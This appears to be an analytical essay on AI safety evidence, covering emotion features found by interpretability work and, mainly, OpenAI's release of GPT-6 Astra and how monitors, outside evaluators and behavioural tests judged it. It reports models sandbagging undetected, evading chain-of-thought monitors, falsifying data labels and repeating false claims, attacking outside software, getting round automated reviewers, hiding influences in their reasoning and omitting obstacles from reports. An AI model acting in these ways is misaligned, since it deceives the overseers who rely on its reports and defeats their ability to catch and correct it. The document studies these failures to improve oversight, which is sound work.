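Interpretability reports increasingly mention emotions, which readers may take as evidence about what a model feels. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers. In one case, it repeatedly worked out that an area was 24, kept writing 48, and declared that a demon had possessed it. The training data had wrongly rewarded 48. An attribution graph traced the answer to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model read the problem.

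Sparse autoencoder features for panic, frustration and self-reproach were active during such episodes. Excluding spurious cases, the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes. It was also active on many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. The system card reports no test of whether these features affected what the model did.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, their activity changed when the only change to a message about taking a painkiller was from a safe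 dose to a dangerous one.

To test whether the directions influence choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between 64 activities in all possible pairs and computed an Elo score for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, which on the usual Elo scale would turn an even choice into a preference of about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points. The researchers also report that emotion directions affect how often the model cheats on tasks, resorts to blackmail or flatters users.

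Inspectors can establish that a representation of an emotion is readable and that the model uses it. Neither result shows that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues state. Representing emotions helps a network predict human writing, because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. The representations also respond to other people's situations. For example, the one for fear becomes active when a user reports a break-in. They track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, with no sign that the model has a lasting mood of its own.

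Failing to find such directions in a new architecture also would not show that the system has no experiences, because no accepted theory ties experience to these directions. Asking the model doesn't settle the question. Opus 4.6 put the probability that it is conscious at 15 to 20% under a variety of prompts, but training shapes such answers, and Anthropic calls its interviews with the model an imperfect source. An inspection report can state that a panic feature was active and how it affected behaviour, but it should list experience as not assessed.

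### When partial evidence still lowers the risk

No safety test can prove that a dangerous property is absent, but a clean inspection can still be useful. It lowers the probability that a model has the property whenever the inspection is more likely to flag a model with the property than one without it. A developer should want a reduction from 5% to 1.2%, for example. The size of the reduction depends on several things that the developer can check.

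Researchers have to estimate the detection rate from cases that resemble the real ones. Anthropic's clean comparison of Opus 4.6 checkpoints has some weight because the same analysis had exposed a problem in an earlier model. But one known success is little evidence of how often the method misses problems, and nobody knows how many it has missed.

Additional tools help only if they miss different things. If a second method also catches 80% and its errors are independent of the first's, two clean results lower a 5% chance to about 0.3%. If it misses exactly the cases the first missed, the chance stays at 1.2%. Two probes trained on the same planted examples probably miss mostly the same cases, whereas a probe and a search of the training data have less in common.

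The developer also must not keep adjusting the model until it passes. Suppose each attempt changes the model only superficially, leaving the property in place, and the inspection catches the property 80% of the time. After five attempts, there is a 67% chance that at least one version has passed. Training directly against a probe is worse, because the model may learn to retain the property in a form the probe misses. A developer who has to fix a problem should therefore reserve some tests for the final version.

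Finally, the benefit depends on what the developer does with the result. In the example, a clean inspection makes the property about a quarter as likely. If the developer responds by granting access that would make any resulting harm ten times as great, the expected harm more than doubles.

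## How developers and evaluators have decided with incomplete evidence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after a press report that the model used recurrent depth. The company had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its published case for release relied on behavioural tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse, and included no search of Astra's activations for hidden aims.

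### The report, the objections and the reply

The technology news outlet *The Information* cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that recurrent depth would appeal to a company because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Critics feared a step towards "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

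Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

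OpenAI could answer Wildeford by showing that Astra's chain of thought is still informative, but no test of Astra can resolve the worry about precedent, which is about what other companies will do next.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details of the architecture later. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred to Pachocki's post. Raschka considers recurrent depth in Astra highly likely but unconfirmed, since a model could also reach twice the depth with twice as many ordinary layers.

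### What a factor of two rules out

If the figure is right, Astra does not reason through thousands of latent steps between tokens. GPT-4 could do little in a single pass, so Hashim infers that a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning.

Outsiders cannot check the figure, because OpenAI has not published how it counts depth or whether the count includes hidden computation that continues from token to token. A week after the launch, Redwood Research published a disclosure proposal that would let a third party verify such numbers.

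Depth is also a poor guide to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. AISI gave the model competition mathematics problems, allowed it no written reasoning, and estimated how long people need for the problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the estimate was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more than an eightfold rise in one generation.

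AISI warned that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the jump is striking compared with Ward and colleagues' projection of 25 minutes by 2030 without latent reasoning. If the two figures rest on comparable problems, which they may not, Astra passed the projection more than three years early. A developer who limits depth should therefore also limit what the model can do without a chain of thought.

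### What OpenAI found about monitorability

OpenAI tested Astra with monitors that saw only its chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or all of these. With the chain of thought alone, monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The gap arose mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and left out evidence the monitors needed. In three tests, the gap largely closed once the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where a patient's opinion influenced the answer. In the health test, Astra's reasoning justified the answer on seemingly independent grounds and did not reveal the patient's influence.

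Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors with full access generally did worse. Some of the gain for action-only monitors was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another test, Astra scored better only because it hid a violation less skilfully, and OpenAI did not interpret that as less intent to hide it.

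The researchers then told Astra to evade monitoring. The results depended heavily on the kind of misconduct:

| What the researchers told Astra to do in secret | What the monitor saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems | Everything, with a monitor tuned to miss very little | Evasion was close to zero |
| The same sabotage | Everything, with OpenAI's production monitoring | Astra sometimes avoided the alert that pages the security team |
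| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge | Chain of thought | The monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol |
| Do poor work on coding tasks | Everything, with the first layer of production monitoring | The monitor caught 2.1% of cases |
| Solve hard mathematics problems during a coding task | Everything | The monitor always noticed |

Sabotage usually requires an action that looks suspicious, but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can look exactly like an honest mistake. A monitor therefore depends on the model's reasoning to tell sandbagging from a mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Activations could help most with detecting sandbagging, because the model's actions and reasoning are both weak evidence of it.

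In one experiment, Astra became harder to monitor without being asked to hide. The researchers told it to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks, down from 100% when nobody mentioned monitoring. A monitor with full access still caught every attack.

### Whether the architecture was responsible

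OpenAI's explanation addresses a narrower question than the one the critics asked. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models, and that the increase was correlated with Astra's growing ability to work without writing. It was still investigating the cause.

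That statement is about control, but most of the drop in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. A looped model could need to write less without getting any better at disguising what it writes. The statement also does not confirm that the architecture changed.

OpenAI does not describe the comparison behind its confidence. A convincing comparison would include a matched control model and measure unwritten reasoning, monitorability and control over written reasoning in both models. A correlation between unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning cannot rule out architecture as a cause, because looping might improve unwritten reasoning and so increase that control indirectly. Wang and colleagues' finding that unwritten reasoning tracks pretraining supports OpenAI's general view but does not show how much a particular design contributed in Astra.

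### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes several delays. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, which put it at the highest level of the company's cybersecurity scale. It still judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal safeguards report informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's final decision.

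The argument in the system card is that Astra is harder to monitor but less likely to do something that a monitor would need to catch. The comparisons with Sol are large:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
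| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with no policy on asking for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

OpenAI also began monitoring tool use by outside customers, as it already did with its own staff. The new system can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while the model works, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. In some uses of the API, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

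Better behaviour can compensate for weaker monitoring, depending on the size of each change. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, leaving one undetected. If Astra misbehaves half as often and the monitor catches 80%, one case still goes undetected. If the monitor catches only 60%, two do. This calculation requires detection rates for ordinary work, which OpenAI does not report.

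The count of serious flags is also less reliable because OpenAI's monitor judged the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misconduct, it would have to catch only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, but a smaller drop could account for part of the improvement. This problem affects the tests with the automated reviewer and the planted target less because they count actions. Flags for one behaviour, searching for credentials, became more frequent.

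Astra also expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicion that the models didn't express could still have affected this comparison.

At the launch, Pachocki called it "very valid" to worry about models that could disable or completely evade monitors, and said that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). In the card, OpenAI promises not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it does not say where the limit is.

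### How OpenAI used Astra's activations

OpenAI does read Astra's activations in normal use. In higher-risk uses, classifiers look for patterns that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content, such as help with a cyberattack. When a classifier flags a pattern, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It also uses what it calls probes to identify refusals in biology tests, but does not specify whether these probes read activations.

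These tools monitor for misuse by people. For detecting misconduct by the model itself, the card mentions activation monitoring only as one of the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI is investigating. It reports no internal measure of test awareness, no experiment that suppresses that awareness and no open search like the one Anthropic described for Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the launch, acknowledges that the monitorability results make it important to develop ways of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought.

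The misuse classifiers show that OpenAI can record and process Astra's activations at scale. The harder problem is finding reliable examples of sandbagging or concealed aims to train a probe on. OpenAI already has runs in which it told Astra to sandbag, which could serve as the first labeled examples. A probe trained on them might only detect the instruction, so researchers would have to test it on underperformance they induced in some other way.

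### How outside evaluators qualified their results

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100 runs. When told in the prompt that false data would harm the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations about the earlier falsifications, it repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

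Taken at face value, zero cases in 20,000 runs puts the rate below about 0.015% for prompts of that kind, with 95% confidence. Apollo found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, included a statement that it was being evaluated. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It could compare the level of awareness only with GPT-5.5's, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

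Three days is also far short of the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues propose for even their lowest access level.

AISI's alignment tests had less favourable results than OpenAI's. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. OpenAI's planted-target test recorded no attacks, although it also used very hard cybersecurity tasks and tempted the model with something outside its assignment. Finding no attacks in one scenario evidently does not rule them out in a fairly similar one.

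AISI does not know how far its result would carry over to real systems. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real. But models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them. AISI was running further experiments on this. Researchers with access to activations could also suppress the model's representation of being in a simulation and see whether the attacks stop. If the attacks stopped, the belief would probably be one of their causes, and researchers could then study how easily the model forms that belief by mistake.

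AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about its overall monitorability. Astra followed instructions about its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, although this control weakened over longer reasoning. AISI could generally understand the reasoning, which was more compressed than in earlier models and contained more phrases of unclear meaning. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and had no time to complete tests in which the model acts with tools. Its alignment tests found no sabotage of safety research, but they covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

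Outside misuse testers had deeper access in some respects. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a version of Astra without the usual refusals. Four private red-teaming companies were told which safeguard layer had blocked each attempt. The card does not describe any outside evaluator of misuse or alignment receiving activations. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo, so more time would not necessarily change that.

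### Whether behavioural tests can support the decision

People who must approve a powerful system want to know how it will act when nobody is testing it. This is hard to predict from behavioural tests if the model recognises them, and more tests of the same kind do not help. Astra's output included suspicion that it was being tested in up to half of Apollo's samples, and nobody has published a measurement of how often it had that suspicion without stating it.

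One answer is to make tests more realistic. For its coding simulation, OpenAI took real tasks from its staff and had Astra continue them with simulated tools. A judge asked to identify the original continuation chose Astra's 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra also mentioned how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored about as often in the simulation as in real use. These similarities make the simulation much more informative than an obviously artificial test.

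However, ordinary tasks seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Neither model received a highest-severity flag in the 54,218 tasks. Even if the monitor missed nothing, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 18,000. Researchers therefore have to stage such opportunities, which again raises the question of whether the tests are realistic.

Another defence of OpenAI's decision is that Astra did not have to be perfectly safe, only safer than Sol, which people were already using. That standard is reasonable if the tests make similar errors for both models, but the known errors favour Astra, because it more often suspects it is being tested and reveals less in its reasoning. Astra was also far more capable at hacking, so a single failure could do more damage. The large improvements in tests that count actions still suggest that Astra follows explicit restrictions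 better, though they give much less support to claims about deliberate deception.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, disputes on similar grounds the card's confident claim that Astra cannot conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while coding, using problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. The full monitor always detected the attempt, so OpenAI thinks such concealment is unlikely. But the same card shows that Astra can underperform on request without detection, and that its measured monitorability falls when someone asks it to be less monitorable. Astra's failure is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same failure would be in a model without these abilities. Nothing in the published results suggests that Astra was hiding the skill, but it would be more accurate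 to say that OpenAI did not observe successful concealment than that Astra is incapable of it.

No published test shows how well any interpretability tool works on Astra, so sceptics can argue that examining the model's internals would not have settled the matter either. That is a good reason not to replace behavioural tests with probes. But even a probe with a modest detection rate would have added information about sandbagging, because OpenAI's monitors missed almost all of it in some tests.

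### The next release

In November, OpenAI reported that during the autumn it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. A developer can therefore respond to incomplete evidence by delaying a release, even if outsiders do not learn which result caused the delay.

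OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to the main findings, as quoted by Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The quoted findings include nothing about inspecting activations. Two months earlier, OpenAI had promised to stop if monitorability fell to a set limit. Monitorability has since fallen further in at least some tests, but the limit is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the new model came to it.

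The biology results show how hard such evidence can be to interpret. OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside evaluators, SecureBio found both gains and losses, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and performed below its ability, but the evaluators may have measured different skills. Comparing the model's activations on questions it unexpectedly failed with those on questions that were truly difficult for it might help to decide between these explanations.

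GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The company also warns that a model doing research could undermine the evidence by altering evaluation code or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. AI agents already do some interpretability work, such as sorting flagged transcripts. An inspection report should therefore record which steps an AI system performed and how people checked them.

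### A sample assurance statement

A developer can make such a decision easier to judge by writing down exactly what it is based on. In the fictional example below, a company wants to connect a looped model to one code repository. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Supported statement | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In coding tasks with up to eight loops per token, inspectors did not find the model holding back from forbidden actions because it recognised a test. | The model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. |
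| Evidence | Inspectors ran 4,000 tasks normally and 4,000 while suppressing the model's representation of being tested. Forbidden actions rose from 0.4% to 0.5% (95% interval for the change: −0.2 to +0.4 percentage points). The limit, fixed in advance, was 2 points. The same procedure caught 19 of 20 copies with the planted behaviour and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 controls. | Interpretability analysis with a 95% detection rate found no deception. |
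| Assumptions | Real cases resemble the planted ones, the tasks resemble the system's future work, and suppression removed most of the model's recognition of tests. No tool passed the checks for activations stored between tokens, so that channel remains uninspected. | None stated. |
| Conditions of connection | The model can use one repository, with no internet access, no memory between sessions and at most eight loops per token. A monitor reads its actions and written reasoning, and a person approves every change before it takes effect. | The model is cleared for use with tools. |
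| Triggers for re-inspection | Any change to the weights, loop limit, memory or tools; a serious alert from the monitor; new evidence that one of the inspection methods fails on this architecture. | The next major release. |

The overstated version turns a search for one behaviour into a claim about deception in general. It also treats 19 detections out of 20 as a known detection rate of 95%, although the lower bound on the rate is about 78%. With a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would cut the odds of the behaviour by a factor of 19. With a 78% detection rate, the factor would be about 4.3. The uninspected channel could reduce that factor further, so the supported statement requires that the repository stay offline and that a person approve each change.
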